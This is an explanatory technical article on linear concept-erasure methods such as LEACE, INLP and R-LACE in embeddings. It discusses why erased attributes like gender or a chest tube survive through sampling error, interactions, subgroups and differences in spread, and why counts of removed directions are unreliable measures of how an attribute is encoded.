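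Removing one direction with SAL from GloVe embeddings of male-biased and female-biased words left a linear classifier's accuracy at 100%, although the theorem implies that one should be enough. Removing a second brought accuracy down to 50.2%. This is probably because the embeddings weren't centred. SAL's formula averages products of embeddings and labels without subtracting the means. If each class has its own label column, the resulting matrix has columns proportional to the two class means, and its top direction can be mostly what those means have in common. Removing that direction would leave most of the difference between the classes, while removing both directions deletes both means and so the difference between them.

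R-LACE treats erasure as a game in which a linear predictor is trained to minimise its loss, while a projection that may delete only a fixed number of dimensions is chosen to maximise that loss. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, solved the game exactly for squared error, where the best projection deletes the direction of the covariance between embedding and label. They found no such formula for logistic regression. Standard methods of convex optimisation don't apply either, because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that contains all such averages, the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It alternates small steps for the predictor and the projection.

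Cross-entropy is a convex loss, so by the theorem, removing the difference between the class means leaves logistic regression no better than a constant guess, and no projection can weaken it further.

Belrose and colleagues compared how well LEACE, R-LACE and INLP remove gender from BERT's last-layer vectors for the biographies in Bias in Bios. R-LACE and INLP could delete up to 100 dimensions, while LEACE deleted one. Only LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long, and INLP fell well short.

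Most of the information about profession survived, as accuracy at predicting it fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues also found that the classifier's chance of recognising a member of a profession depended less on the person's gender. The gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084 on average across professions. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem because LEACE equalises the mean embeddings of all men and all women, but the means for men and women within a profession, such as surgeons, can still differ.

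### A threshold can still beat chance

The theorem covers convex losses, and accuracy isn't based on one. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however far the score is from the boundary. Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate and two equally common classes, red and blue. Red takes the value −2 with probability 1/3 and +1 with probability 2/3. Blue takes the value +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Both means are zero, so the embedding is linearly guarded. But guessing red for positive values and blue for negative ones is right 67% of the time.

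Training with a convex loss gives no reason to use this rule. Code red as +1 and blue as −1, and let the prediction be *a* times the coordinate *x*. The expected squared error for red is

(1/3)(−2*a* − 1)² + (2/3)(*a* − 1)² = 1 + 2*a*²

and blue gives the same result. The best weight is therefore *a* = 0, which is a constant guess. Any other weight makes the rare mistakes so costly that they outweigh the more frequent successes.

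In a more extreme case, red is +1 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01, and blue is again the mirror image. Both means are still zero, and the same cut is right 99% of the time. Haghighatkhah and colleagues saw this weakness in their method, since a few outliers can pull a class mean far from most of its points. As an alternative, they proposed replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a central point chosen to maximize the smallest number of the class's points that any flat cut through it leaves on one side. This guarantees some misclassifications, but not many in high dimensions. For 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, the general bound guarantees only 25. Tukey medians also require a great deal of computation in so many dimensions, so the researchers recommend Mean Projection in practice.

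Ravfogel and colleagues' *Null It Out* defined linear guarding by accuracy. Taken literally, that definition is much stricter than requiring equal means. If two classes are equally common and no threshold along any direction separates them better than chance, they have the same distribution along every direction. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, their full distributions are then the same, so the embedding is statistically independent of the class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, also by Ravfogel and colleagues, instead required the V-information to be smaller than some tolerance *ε*. For cross-entropy, Belrose and colleagues' definition is equivalent to meeting that requirement for every positive *ε*.

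The choice of measure also affects how to interpret experiments. Many report the AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that equal means don't force every linear score to 0.5. In the example with 67% accuracy, a random red point scores higher than a random blue one with probability 4/9, or 0.44, so the same score looks better than chance by accuracy and slightly worse than chance by AUROC.

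### The guarantee weakens on new data

LEACE and Mean Projection make the class means equal in the sample used to fit them. On new data they leave the sampling error described earlier, a mean difference with a squared length of roughly (*m* − 1)/(*n* *p*(1 − *p*)), which is of the order of *m*/*n*. The factor is *m* − 1 because the edit deletes the *estimated* mean difference, so only the error perpendicular to it remains. If the signal is already large compared with the error, a stronger signal doesn't increase this remainder.

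Jin and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic data. They drew vectors of 1,024 independent, normally distributed numbers and labelled each vector by the sign of its first number, so deleting that number erases the label completely. Without using this fact, they estimated the mean difference from a sample and projected it out. They then trained a new logistic regression probe on 2,000 other vectors and tested it on 2,000 more. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

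| Examples used to fit the edit | Typical angle between estimated and true mean difference | AUROC of the new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76° | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 52° | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 42° | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 32° | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 24° | 0.572 |

The AUROC values are Jin and colleagues' results, and the angles follow from the formula for the sampling error. With 100 examples, the estimate is mostly noise, and deleting it leaves 97% of the length of the true mean difference. Even with 8,000 examples, about 41% is left. When Jin and colleagues deleted the first number instead, the probe's AUROC was 0.499. So the probe succeeded in the other runs entirely because of estimation error. A linear probe that succeeds after an edit is therefore not by itself evidence that the attribute has a second encoding.

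The same trend appeared in real embeddings from V-JEPA2, a video model, when LEACE was used to remove information about whether a hand was touching an object. On still images, the AUROC of a new linear probe fell from 0.876 when LEACE was fitted on 100 examples to 0.647 when it was fitted on 6,000. On video frames, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000. The sets used to fit the edit, train the probe and test it shared no source videos.

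That three-way split is essential because a probe at chance is evidence about new data only if it trained on examples not used to fit the edit. After the edit, the examples used to fit it have exactly equal class means, so a logistic regression trained on them learns weights of zero and gives every input the same score. Its AUROC is then exactly 0.5 even on new test data, however poor the edit is. Jin and colleagues call such a result an algebraic sanity check.

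*Erasing the Wrong Thing* found that the remainder can be small with plenty of data. It tested LEACE on CelebA, a collection of labelled face photographs, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. Linear probes trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. New linear probes tested on other people's faces averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. Estimation error alone could account for this. With 768 dimensions, roughly 93,000 fitting images and an attribute shared by 20% of the faces, the same formula gives an AUROC of about 0.56 for a probe that uses the exact leftover direction.

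Someone publishing a fixed, labelled set of embeddings can avoid the problem by fitting LEACE on that same data, which makes the set's class means exactly equal.

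## Does the number of directions removed show how many directions encode the attribute?

Deleting one dimension is enough to linearly guard a binary attribute, but INLP usually deletes many more. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe and trained 300 classifiers on BERT's vectors for the biographies. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Such counts depend on the probe, the amount of data and the coordinates of the embedding, so they can't show whether a network stores a property compactly or spreads it widely, although other researchers have since used them to judge this.

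### Different counts for the same attribute

Haghighatkhah and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the male-biased and female-biased words in GloVe to 50.6% with one Mean Projection. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach about the same accuracy. It also disturbed the embeddings more. After 35 rounds, INLP had changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, while Mean Projection changed 8.

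After 35 rounds, the similarities between word vectors matched human judgements better, with a correlation of 0.489 on a standard test, compared with 0.373. The improvement seems to come from deleting dimensions, whatever they encode, rather than from removing subtler traces of gender. Most of it came between rounds 8 and 14, when linear probes could barely detect gender any more. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one Mean Projection with 34 projections along random directions, the correlation still averaged 0.478.

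Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to hide gender within each profession, so they trained each of the 300 classifiers for BERT on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. The 28 professions give 28 mean differences between men and women, so there are at most 28 directions to delete. Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted those and got similar results. Accuracy at predicting profession was 75.2%, compared with 74.7% after INLP, though the gap between men and women was somewhat larger (0.083 compared with 0.065).

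Attributes with more classes show the same mismatch. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE 17. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the methods on three grammatical attributes, again in BERT:

| Attribute | Classes | Directions deleted by INLP | Directions deleted by LEACE | Majority baseline | Linear accuracy after INLP | Linear accuracy after LEACE |
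|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 41 | 779 | 41 | 11.4% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 765 | 45 | 13.2% | 10.8% | 16.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 240 | 12 | 31.8% | 33.9% | 25.9% |

INLP erased the first two attributes a little more thoroughly than LEACE, but it also removed most of the information BERT uses to predict words. BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7% after INLP removed dependency information, and to 86.8% after LEACE did.

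The 779 directions in the first row can't all be independent, because BERT's embeddings have only 768 dimensions. In a version of the experiment where BERT couldn't see the target word, INLP removed 900 directions for fine part of speech, but the embeddings lost only 440 dimensions, so about half of the directions were combinations of the others. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also needed more rounds than the original amnesic probing study, which they attributed to random factors such as the probes' initial weights.

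A more recent comparison, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used language models' activations for correct and incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. Before any edit, linear probes for correctness had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.94 on five models. Deleting one direction with R-LACE lowered the AUROCs to between 0.48 and 0.51, whereas 32 rounds of INLP lowered them only to between 0.58 and 0.75. The R-LACE result is evidence of erasure only if new probes were trained after the deletion, since deleting a probe's own direction always makes that probe useless. The INLP result doesn't depend on this, because a score above 0.5 has to come from a direction that the 32 rounds didn't delete.

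### How one mean difference can produce a long count

Each orthogonal projection multiplies the length of the mean difference by the sine of the angle between the mean difference and the deleted direction. If that angle were 60 degrees in every round, about 1% of the mean difference would be left after 32 rounds. At 80 degrees, 61% would be left. Real angles vary from round to round, but a large number of removed directions can simply mean that the probes' directions are at large angles to the mean difference.

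Overfitting, like correlated noise, can cause a large angle. On GPT-2, the first INLP classifier in Cho and colleagues' experiment reached an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data, while probes tested on new questions reached only about 0.8. Part of that classifier's direction must therefore reflect chance patterns in the training sample.

One can also easily find many perpendicular directions that all predict an attribute. Suppose the difference between the class averages is (1, 0). The averages then differ along both (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. In 300 dimensions, one can choose 300 perpendicular directions that each make an angle of about 87 degrees with a single mean difference, and each would predict the attribute weakly.

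### Changing the coordinates changes the count

Jin and colleagues prove that the number of directions removed can change even when the information in the embedding stays the same. They use the earlier example in which the label is the sign of *S*, *N* is independent noise, and the embedding is (*S* + *aN*, *N*).

If *a* = 0, the embedding is (*S*, *N*). A least-squares classifier finds the first coordinate, and INLP deletes it. Only noise is left, so INLP stops after removing one direction.

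If *a* is any other number, the classifier's direction is not parallel to the mean difference. Deleting the classifier's direction leaves a score that still correlates with the label, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the rest of the embedding.

But the two embeddings contain the same information, because subtracting *a* times the second coordinate from the first turns (*S* + *aN*, *N*) back into (*S*, *N*). If the next layer of a network starts by multiplying the embedding by a matrix, that matrix can include this subtraction, so two networks could produce identical outputs and still have different INLP counts. Deleting one dimension is also enough to remove *S* for every *a*, because replacing the first coordinate with zero leaves only *N*.

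The count changes because INLP relies on right angles. Rotating an embedding preserves them, but stretching or shearing it (sliding points sideways in proportion to their height, as this example does) changes which directions are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues prove that the result extends beyond plain least squares to any finite ridge penalty, a common way to keep a classifier's weights small.

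They prove a similar result for attributes made up of several numbers. For *r* numbers, the procedure can delete either *r* or 2*r* dimensions from a 2*r*-dimensional embedding, depending on *a*. In a related simulation, two directions out of eight held all the information about a two-number attribute. INLP deleted two directions when the researchers only rotated the embedding. When they stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, INLP deleted all eight in every trial.

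Whitening the embeddings first would make the count independent of such changes, as Jin and colleagues prove for any measure of angles that changes consistently with the coordinates. But for a binary attribute, the count would then be uninformative. The least-squares direction is parallel to the mean difference in whitened coordinates, so INLP with the exact covariances would always stop after one round, whichever model produced the embeddings.

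### Four quantities called "dimension"

The question is confusing partly because "the number of dimensions that encode an attribute" can mean several things. Jin and colleagues distinguish, among others, the number of underlying variables that determine the label, the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains everything the embedding reveals about the attribute, the size of the smallest edit that guards the attribute, and the number of rounds a procedure runs before it stops.

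In their example, the first three quantities are always one, and only the last changes with *a*. The first three can also differ from one another. Suppose the embedding is (*S*₁, *S*₂), two independent normal variables, and the label is "yes" only if both are positive. Predicting the label as well as possible requires both numbers. But the difference between the class means points along (1, 1), so deleting that one direction is enough for linear guardedness.

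| Quantity | (*S*, *N*), label is the sign of *S* | (*S* + *N*, *N*), same label | (*S*₁, *S*₂), "yes" if both are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest subspace with all the information | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest edit that guards linearly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds of INLP with least squares | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The number of directions removed is higher than the number that encode the attribute in the second example and lower in the third. Cho and colleagues point out that the count can be too low when discussing their own R-LACE result. Removing one direction is always enough to guard a binary attribute linearly, so its success doesn't show whether the underlying mechanism has one dimension or eight.

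They therefore tried other estimates. The first ranks directions by their covariance with the label and finds how many of them give the best predictions. For all eleven models they tested, this number was between two and eight. But this estimate has the same weakness as INLP's count. For the embedding (*S* + *N*, *N*), the direction with the highest covariance is the first coordinate, but a classifier also needs the second to cancel the noise, so the method would count two dimensions for a label that depends on *S* alone.

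The other estimate comes from distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace where swapping the contents between a correct and an incorrect answer flips a classifier's prediction. Performance peaked at between one and five dimensions in five models, but the peaks are shallow. For Llama-3B the AUROC was 0.943 with one dimension and 0.944 with two, and for GPT-2 it was 0.751 with one and 0.762 with five. These results are good evidence that the method doesn't need many dimensions, but the evidence that it needs more than one is weak.

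### The video-model study and the tests that followed

Jin and colleagues were responding to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, in which Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined the video models V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They repeatedly trained linear probes and deleted the directions the probes found, until the probes performed at chance. About a third of the way through the network, this required deleting roughly 20 directions for whether a video was physically possible and 40 to 50 for an object's direction of motion. Near the output, it required deleting up to 80 for direction of motion. Joseph and colleagues concluded that the models spread physical variables over many dimensions, unlike a physics engine, which would store each one compactly.

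*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) used a similar procedure and estimated that only two or three directions dominate the distinction between possible and impossible physics. Differences in models, data or stopping rules might explain the gap between this estimate and 20, but a property of the encoding shouldn't depend on those differences.

Jin and colleagues ran the published procedure on artificial data in which they knew how many directions encoded the attribute. They drew random angles, represented each one by its sine and cosine, and mixed in two noise variables as before. A two-dimensional subspace of the resulting four-dimensional embedding always contained all the information about the angle. In each round, they trained a probe to predict the sine and cosine, then deleted both directions it used. They stopped when a new probe explained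 less than 10% of the variance in held-out data or missed the angle by more than 80 degrees on average.

With 4,000 examples and no mixing, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. It also did so with weak mixing (*a* = 0.25), where the leftover signal was too faint to pass the threshold. For every tested value of *a* from 0.5 upwards, all 20 runs took at least two rounds. At *a* = 1 they averaged 5.75 rounds, even though the researchers capped each run at eight. Each round removed two directions, so the count of removed directions averaged 11.5 in a space of four dimensions.

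Some of these deletions must have repeated earlier ones, probably because the probes' weights didn't start at zero. Starting at zero guarantees that each new INLP direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Sample size also affected the number of rounds. With only 500 examples, 45% of the runs went to a second round even without any mixing.

Jin and colleagues then used real embeddings from V-JEPA2, where the attribute was whether a hand is touching an object. They reversibly stretched the embeddings by different amounts in different directions, rescaled each coordinate in the usual way, and deleted ten directions. They undid the stretching before testing, so that every probe worked in the original coordinates. After the ten deletions, the AUROC was 0.60 for the unstretched embeddings, 0.67 when the most stretched direction was stretched twice as much as the least, and 0.79 when the ratio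 was ten. Rotating the embeddings in twenty different ways made no difference.

The effect persisted when Jin and colleagues trained and tuned a new probe for every version on separate images. After ten deletions, the AUROC was 0.665 for the original embeddings and averaged 0.776 for those stretched by a ratio of ten. The tests show that a mild, reversible change can alter the result in a real model. They don't show how much counts vary between networks that people train, because Jin and colleagues designed the distortions themselves.

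### What a count can still show

One defense of the counts is that a trained network depends on its particular coordinates. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so shearing the embedding would change what they compute unless the weights changed too. Someone editing a particular model may also want to know how many orthogonal deletions a given probe requires. If INLP achieves guardedness, the number of independent dimensions it deleted is an upper limit on how many a guarding edit needs to delete. Jin and colleagues accept such counts as long as researchers state the coordinates, the probe and the stopping rule.

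They also accept that Joseph and colleagues have other evidence that motion is encoded in a distributed way. Individual units in the network respond most strongly to particular directions of motion, and together these directions cover the full circle. Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the encoded direction of motion by editing the activations. Editing along one probe's direction left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from the target, hardly better than chance, but editing along all the probe directions together brought the error below half a degree. This result is much stronger evidence than a count of the directions removed, although the test measured what probes decoded from the activations, not what the model then predicted about the video.

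Redundancy is harder to establish. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared two ways of locating gender in BERT's vectors for the biographies. Probes predicted gender as well from either the direction found by logistic regression alone or the part that LEACE deletes alone as from the whole embedding. Gender was still easy to predict after the logistic regression direction was deleted, but LEACE removed nearly all linear access to it. Naowarat and colleagues take the two different subspaces, each with full information about gender, as a sign that the embeddings store gender redundantly.

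The same pattern occurs in the example with *S* and *N*, even though nothing in it is duplicated. For any nonzero *a*, the score on the least-squares direction (1, −*a*) is a multiple of *S*, and LEACE deletes (*S*, 0). Both contain all the information about the label. Their directions differ because LEACE is an oblique projection.

Deleting coordinates gives more direct evidence that the information is spread across them. Using videos of hands about to touch objects, Jin and colleagues took the 50 of V-JEPA2's 1,024 coordinates that individually best predicted contact and replaced each with its average. This lowered an existing probe's AUROC by 0.044 to 0.068 more than replacing 50 random coordinates did, depending on the layer. For a newly trained probe, the extra drop was at most 0.0014. So information about contact is available from many coordinates. But a single direction could account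 for this, because one direction can have a small component along all 1,024 coordinates.

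## How can an attribute survive when its classes have the same mean?

Linear guardedness constrains only the class means. Two classes of embeddings with the same mean can still differ in their spread, in which values occur together, or in the shape of the region they fill. A nonlinear probe can use any of these differences to predict the attribute.

### Different spread

Suppose an embedding is a single number *x*, and two equally common classes both follow a normal distribution with mean 0. The red class has variance 1 and the blue class has variance 4. LEACE would not change this embedding, because the class means are already equal.

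Values far from zero are more likely to be blue. To find the best place to draw the line, we compare the heights of the two bell curves at *x*. The red curve is proportional to *e*<sup>−*x*²/2</sup> and the blue one to ½*e*<sup>−*x*²/8</sup>, so the logarithm of their ratio is

ln 2 − (3/8) *x*²

This is positive when *x*² is below 1.85, so the best rule is to guess red between −1.36 and 1.36 and blue everywhere else. The rule is right for 83% of red points and 50% of blue ones, or 66% overall. A linear probe can cut the number line only once, and the best single cut is right 58% of the time. Logistic regression would not find that cut, because its best weight is zero when the means are equal.

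An accuracy of 66% is modest, but embeddings have hundreds of coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, their log ratios add up, and the rule for *n* coordinates is to guess red when

*x*₁² + … + *x*<sub>n</sub>² < 1.85 *n*

With ten coordinates, the sum of squares averages 10 for red and 40 for blue, and the threshold is 18.5. The rule correctly classifies 95% of red points and 92% of blue points, or about 93% overall. The gap between the two averages is ten times as large as with one coordinate, but the random variation around each average is only √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

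The same arithmetic applies to differences too small to notice on any one coordinate. If the blue variance is 1.1 instead of 4, the best rule is right 51% of the time with one coordinate and 82% of the time with 768 independent coordinates. The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, so combining them probably helps less.

For normal classes with the same mean and covariance matrices Σ<sub>red</sub> and Σ<sub>blue</sub>, the log ratio is a constant plus

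½ *x*<sup>T</sup>(Σ<sub>blue</sub><sup>−1</sup> − Σ<sub>red</sub><sup>−1</sup>) *x*

The attribute survives wherever the covariance matrices of its two classes differ. LEACE deletes only one dimension for a binary attribute, so the classes generally still differ in spread along the other dimensions. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) notes that guarding perfectly against quadratic predictors would require the classes to have equal covariances as well as equal means.

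Avitan and colleagues found signs of this mechanism in real embeddings. They applied LEACE to activations from 13 language models, then deleted the two directions along which the class variances still differed most. After each edit, they trained a small neural network to predict the attribute. The table gives average accuracies over the 13 models.

| Attribute | Majority baseline | After LEACE | After also deleting two directions |
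|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender in biographies | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety of a response | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

For sycophancy, deleting two directions removed nearly all the information the network could still detect. We would expect this if the classes differed mainly in spread along those directions, but it doesn't prove that they did, because deleting a direction removes every kind of pattern along it. For gender, most of the remaining information survived the deletion. It might consist of small differences in spread over many directions, or of something other than spread.

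### Interactions between properties

An attribute can also hide in the relation between two coordinates, neither of which predicts it alone. Let the attribute *z* be +1 or −1, and let *g* be some other property that is also +1 or −1. The two are independent and all their values are equally likely. The embedding is

(*z*, *g*, *gz*)

The three coordinates are uncorrelated and the mean difference is (2, 0, 0), so LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the other two unchanged.

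| *z* | *g* | Edited embedding |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (0, +1, +1) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, +1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (0, −1, +1) |

Both classes now have a mean of zero, so the embedding is linearly guarded. But the product of the second and third coordinates is *g* × *gz* = *g*²*z* = *z*, because *g*² is always 1. A probe that can multiply these two coordinates therefore always recovers the attribute.

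When plotted, the edited points form the four corners of a square, with each class at two opposite corners. A straight line can classify at most three of the corners correctly. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here *gz* is −1 exactly when *z* and *g* differ.

There is evidence that language models store products like *gz* as well as *z* and *g*, so the example is less contrived than it looks. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, trained linear probes on activations of LLaMA-2-13B for statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements were negated and, independently, half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The model has no obvious use for knowing whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears, and Marks expected probes for such combinations to fail.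 They were perfect or nearly perfect for every pair of properties tested.

In one variation, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each of them, and did the same for the statements without a negation. This gives the two classes the same mean, just as Oracle LEACE does. Linear probes could no longer detect negation, but they could still detect the XOR of negation and name. They should also have been able to detect the name, because each name was equally common in both classes. If so, the edited activations contained both *g* and *gz*, where *z* is negation and *g* is the name. Multiplying the answers of a linear probe for each would then reveal which statements were negated, though Marks didn't test this.

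Marks also shuffled the model's weights to test whether any large network would produce XORs by accident. Probes on the shuffled model could still recover the name and the negation, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two was no better than 75%, which a straight line can reach by separating one corner of the square from the other three. So the XOR in the real model depends on something the model learned.

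What it learned, and why, is less clear. Rohin Shah, whose claim prompted the experiments, pointed out that a model with *z*, *g* and *gz* can compute any yes-or-no function of *z* and *g* as a weighted sum. For example, (*z* + *g* + *gz* − 1)/2 is +1 if both are +1, and −1 otherwise. The product would then be a general-purpose ingredient for later layers. A reply to the post by Marks suggested interference instead. Suppose the model represents *z* by adding or subtracting a vector, but this vector is *u* + *w* when *g* is +1 and *u* − *w* when *g* is −1. The contribution to the embedding is then

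*z*(*u* + *gw*) = *zu* + *gz* *w*

so the direction *w* contains the product *gz*, although the model never set out to compute it. On this account, an interaction appears whenever the vector for one attribute depends systematically on another property, which seems likely to be common in a network that packs many properties into limited space.

One objection is that linear probes would generalise much worse than they do if embeddings encoded XORs everywhere. A probe trained only on Alice's statements can't distinguish *z* from *gz*, because the two are identical in its training data. If both were equally prominent, the probe would weight them equally and do no better than chance on Bob's statements. But a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's.

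Probes probably generalise because XORs are less prominent than the properties they combine. When Marks ranked the directions in the activations by variance, name and negation were among the first three, and their XOR became visible only after the fifth. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a toy network involving the logical AND of its inputs. Both an input and the XOR of two inputs were linearly readable, but the weight vector needed to read the XOR was about 2.4 times as long. Most training procedures penalise large weights, so a probe that could use either would tend to use the plain input. But once erasure has deleted the prominent direction, a probe trained afterwards is likely to use the faint one.

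A network can also convert an XOR from a nonlinear pattern in one layer to a linear one in the next when its task requires the XOR. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a small transformer learned a task in which each answer depends on the XOR of neighbouring bits. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the neighbouring bits but predicted their XOR no better than chance. After the second layer, they predicted the XOR with 98.4% accuracy.

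The board game Othello provides a natural case of an attribute stored mainly as a product. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, Li and colleagues probed a network trained on Othello for whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes made many errors, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes succeed if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour is the XOR of its ownership and whose turn it is. So the network stored something like *gz* without any erasure, and anyone looking for *z* with a linear probe would have concluded that it was barely encoded.

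### Subgroups

In the edited embedding (0, *g*, *gz*), the third coordinate equals *z* when *g* is +1 and −*z* when *g* is −1. A linear probe trained on either subgroup alone predicts the attribute perfectly, but the two patterns cancel over the whole population. Ravfogel and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020 with their example of gender among nurses.

Before the edit, the mean difference is (2, 0, 2) in one subgroup and (2, 0, −2) in the other. LEACE deletes a single direction, which in this example is their average, and leaves (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that LEACE always leaves a mean difference in at least one of two subgroups if their original mean differences are nonzero and not parallel. This holds even when the attribute and the subgroup are independent, as they are here.

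If the attribute and the subgroup are associated, there is a further problem that no choice of edit can avoid. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, and that 80 of the ill patients and 20 of the healthy ones have a chest tube. The hospital wants to share embeddings that help to diagnose the disease without revealing who has a tube. Imagine that one coordinate is 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. Its average is 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for patients without, so it isn't guarded. Subtracting 0.6 from everyone with a tube makes both averages 0.2:

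| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.4 | 1 |
| Healthy | −0.6 | 0 |

After the edit, anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can use the coordinate to tell whether the patient has a tube, which wasn't possible before. The coordinate is also less useful for predicting the diagnosis, because ill patients with a tube are now closer to healthy patients without one.

The general result follows from splitting the covariance between embedding and attribute into a part within the subgroups and a part between them. Let *q* be the share of people in subgroup 1, let *c*₀ and *c*₁ be the covariances within the two subgroups, let *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ be the subgroups' mean embeddings, and let *ρ*₀ and *ρ*₁ be the shares of people in each who have the attribute. Guarding makes the total covariance zero, so

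(1 − *q*) *c*₀ + *q* *c*₁ = −*q*(1 − *q*)(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₀)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

If the attribute is more common in one subgroup than in the other, and the two subgroups still have different mean embeddings after the edit, the right-hand side isn't zero. Then at least one of *c*₀ and *c*₁ is nonzero, so the attribute is linearly readable within at least one subgroup.

Making an embedding statistically independent of the attribute *z* doesn't prevent this either. An embedding that consists only of *gz* is independent of *z*, but anyone who knows the subgroup *g* can recover *z* from it. The paper proves that if the attribute and the subgroup are associated, any embedding that is independent of the attribute but informative about the subgroup must reveal something about the attribute within the subgroups.

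The study tested this on CANDID-PTX, 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

The researchers measured how well a probe could detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, again using AUROC. Logistic regression scored 0.822 before LEACE and 0.606 after it. The better of logistic regression and a small neural network scored 0.870 before and 0.771 after. Part of the 0.606 comes from sampling error, because the probe was tested on new patients. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same embeddings that would be released, making the overall means exactly equal, logistic regression still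 scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. This effect is small, but sampling error in the edit can't explain it.

These linear scores probably understate what a linear probe could find in each group, because the logistic regression received the diagnosis as an extra input but applied the same weights to the embedding in both groups. In the example with *g* and *gz*, such a probe would learn nothing, because the useful weight has opposite signs in the two subgroups. However, only 170 images in the collection show a tube without a pneumothorax, so the estimates for patients without the disease are based on few cases.

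A check of the whole population would have missed the problem. After LEACE, the best probe without the diagnosis scored 0.804 for the tube, while the diagnosis alone scored 0.886. Someone comparing these scores might conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

The study also tried an earlier method that uses each patient's label to subtract the overall mean difference, much as in the example with 200 patients. This method made the tube easier to detect within diagnosis groups than in the unedited embeddings, raising the neural network's AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image model.

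The researchers' alternative deletes the mean differences within each diagnosis group but leaves the embedding as a whole unguarded. It preserved more information about the diagnosis than LEACE did. A linear probe for pneumothorax scored 0.907 on the original embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the alternative. Nonlinear probes still detected the tube about as well as they did after LEACE (0.767).

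The pattern was different for the 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA face photographs, where most associations were weak. The best probes averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 within subgroups after LEACE. But for embeddings from the image model CLIP, logistic regression averaged 0.579, and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations. So most of the information that survived in the face embeddings was nonlinear, even within a subgroup.

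### Shapes, clusters and codes

Two classes can have the same mean and the same covariances and still be easy to tell apart. Extending the earlier example, let *h* be a third independent property and let the edited embedding be (*g*, *h*, *ghz*). Within each class, all three coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and any two are uncorrelated. A probe has to multiply all three to recover *z*.

An attribute can also survive when its classes are made up of clusters on a curve. Some language models represent the months of the year as points around a circle. If the circle were perfect and the months evenly spaced, the odd-numbered months would form one hexagon and the even-numbered months another, rotated by 30 degrees. The two hexagons would have the same centre and the same spread in every direction. No linear or quadratic predictor could then beat a constant guess at whether a month's number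 is odd, but a probe that can draw a boundary around each month would always be right.

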